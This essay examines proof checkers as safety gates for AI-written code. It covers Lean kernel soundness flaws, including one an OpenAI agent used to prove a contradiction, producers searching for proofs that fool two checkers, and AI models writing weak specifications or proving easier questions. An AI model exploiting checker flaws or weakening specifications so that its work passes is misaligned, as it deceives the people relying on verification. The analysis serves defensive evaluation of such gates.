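Relying on a proof means trusting the proof checker. Lean's kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) checks every step of a proof, and a flaw in it could make false statements appear proved. Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed five soundness flaws in the kernel.

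The release notes from Lean (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding the first flaw, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem. The flaw did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from someone who may be dishonest.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and it depended on a flaw in Lean's kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report, according to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

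A second checker does not fully solve this problem. An independent Lean checker called nanoda did not have the flaw, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, according to Lean. Two checkers with unrelated flaws will catch most accidental errors, but a producer that tests its proofs against both can look for one that both accept.

Lean reports that the developers fixed three more flaws in September, all found through AI adversarial testing. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) adds that OpenAI had reported them, and that an OpenAI agent used one to write two different proofs of a contradiction.

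The rest of the system can also fail. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a short, meaningless proof that Lean displayed as checked. The firm found the flaw, which was in a text-handling function, while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns about a Lean option that speeds up some proofs by running compiled code. Anyone who allows this option has to trust Lean's whole compiler as well as its kernel, and known compiler bugs have produced proofs of false statements.

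These flaws matter more for a gate than for ordinary mathematics, where someone would soon question a two-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody would read the proofs on a host that loads thousands of programs a day. Such a host would do better with a checker for a much narrower kind of proof, such as the verified checker in *Keel*. Even Keel's soundness proof relies on a model of how the compiled C code behaves on a real machine, so its developers also fuzzed the checker.

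### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Even a perfect proof checker establishes only the statement that someone gave it. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task that asks for the largest number in a list. In simplified form:

```
specification     the result is at least 0
program           always return 0
for 5, 3, 7       returns 0, but the right answer is 7
```

The program meets its specification, so the proof is correct. But the specification is too weak to rule out a useless program.

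To measure how often such problems could go unnoticed, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing method for writing verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those contained no statement of what the result should be, so Dafny had checked only properties such as whether the program would finish. Only 1.9% had a statement that referred to a separate specification.

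The 1.9% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a statement can be meaningful without referring to a separate document. The method's example for the model also contained no such statement, so the model was following instructions. Still, the 99.1% figure alone would have badly misled readers.

Their own system required every program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes a related problem in mathematics, where a model replaces the original question with an easier one and proves that instead.

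Confinement largely avoids this problem because the host chooses the rule to be checked. A model can't weaken "never access memory outside these 4 GiB" as it can weaken a specification it writes itself. The host can also spend months getting the rule right, since it doesn't depend on what each program is for.

### AI-written kernel extensions

Several research systems already use language models to write eBPF programs. *KEN* (2023), by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, describes a system in which a language model writes an eBPF program from a request in English, and the system then uses symbolic execution to test whether the program matches the request. KEN produced correct programs for 80% of requests, 2.67 times the rate of a simpler system that also used a language model.

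SchedCP, which Zheng, Hu and colleagues introduced in *Towards Agentic OS* (2025), does the same for schedulers. Agents study what a machine is running, then choose or write a scheduler to suit it. Before deployment, each new scheduler goes through the eBPF verifier as well as SchedCP's own analysis and trial runs. The best result was a 1.79-fold improvement in performance.

Both systems rely on the verifier to protect the kernel and on other tests to judge whether the code is useful. Those tests need something to test against. A speed measurement can identify a faster scheduler, but it won't show that the scheduler gives too little time to a task nobody thought to measure.

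### Is such a gate worth having?

A sound checker limits a program to its own memory and the permitted calls, even if nobody understands the code and however many attempts the producer made. The check takes a fraction of a second and needs no reviewer, which is valuable because AI can write code much faster than people can review it. The host's developers can concentrate on the permitted calls and the checks on returned values, which stay the same when the program changes.

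People may read more into a checker's acceptance than it means. If a company calls its AI-written code "verified", a manager may reasonably assume that somebody has shown it to be correct, and may cut back on testing. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* also points out that mathematics alone can't show that a real system does only what its model allows, and Spectre and Rowhammer exploit gaps between the two. The trusted code that a proof relies on can also contain mistakes. *who watches the watchers* reports that 105 million test runs of a verified compression program found no memory errors in the verified code. They did find one in Lean's runtime, and a way to make the program fail in a part that had no specification.

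How much a gate helps depends on what the accepted code is allowed to do. An AI-written image decoder that can only read a file and return pixels is a good candidate, since bad pixels do little harm. An eBPF network filter is a poor candidate if the gate is the only check. The filter decides which traffic the machine accepts, and one that drops every packet can still pass the verifier. The decoder also needs a much smaller checker than the filter.

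Stating exactly what the checker established partly remedies the false-confidence problem. Vempaty and colleagues want developers to report more than the share of programs a checker accepts, in particular whether the specifications are meaningful. For a sandboxed program, the label could be "confined to 4 GiB of memory, with no network access; output not tested".
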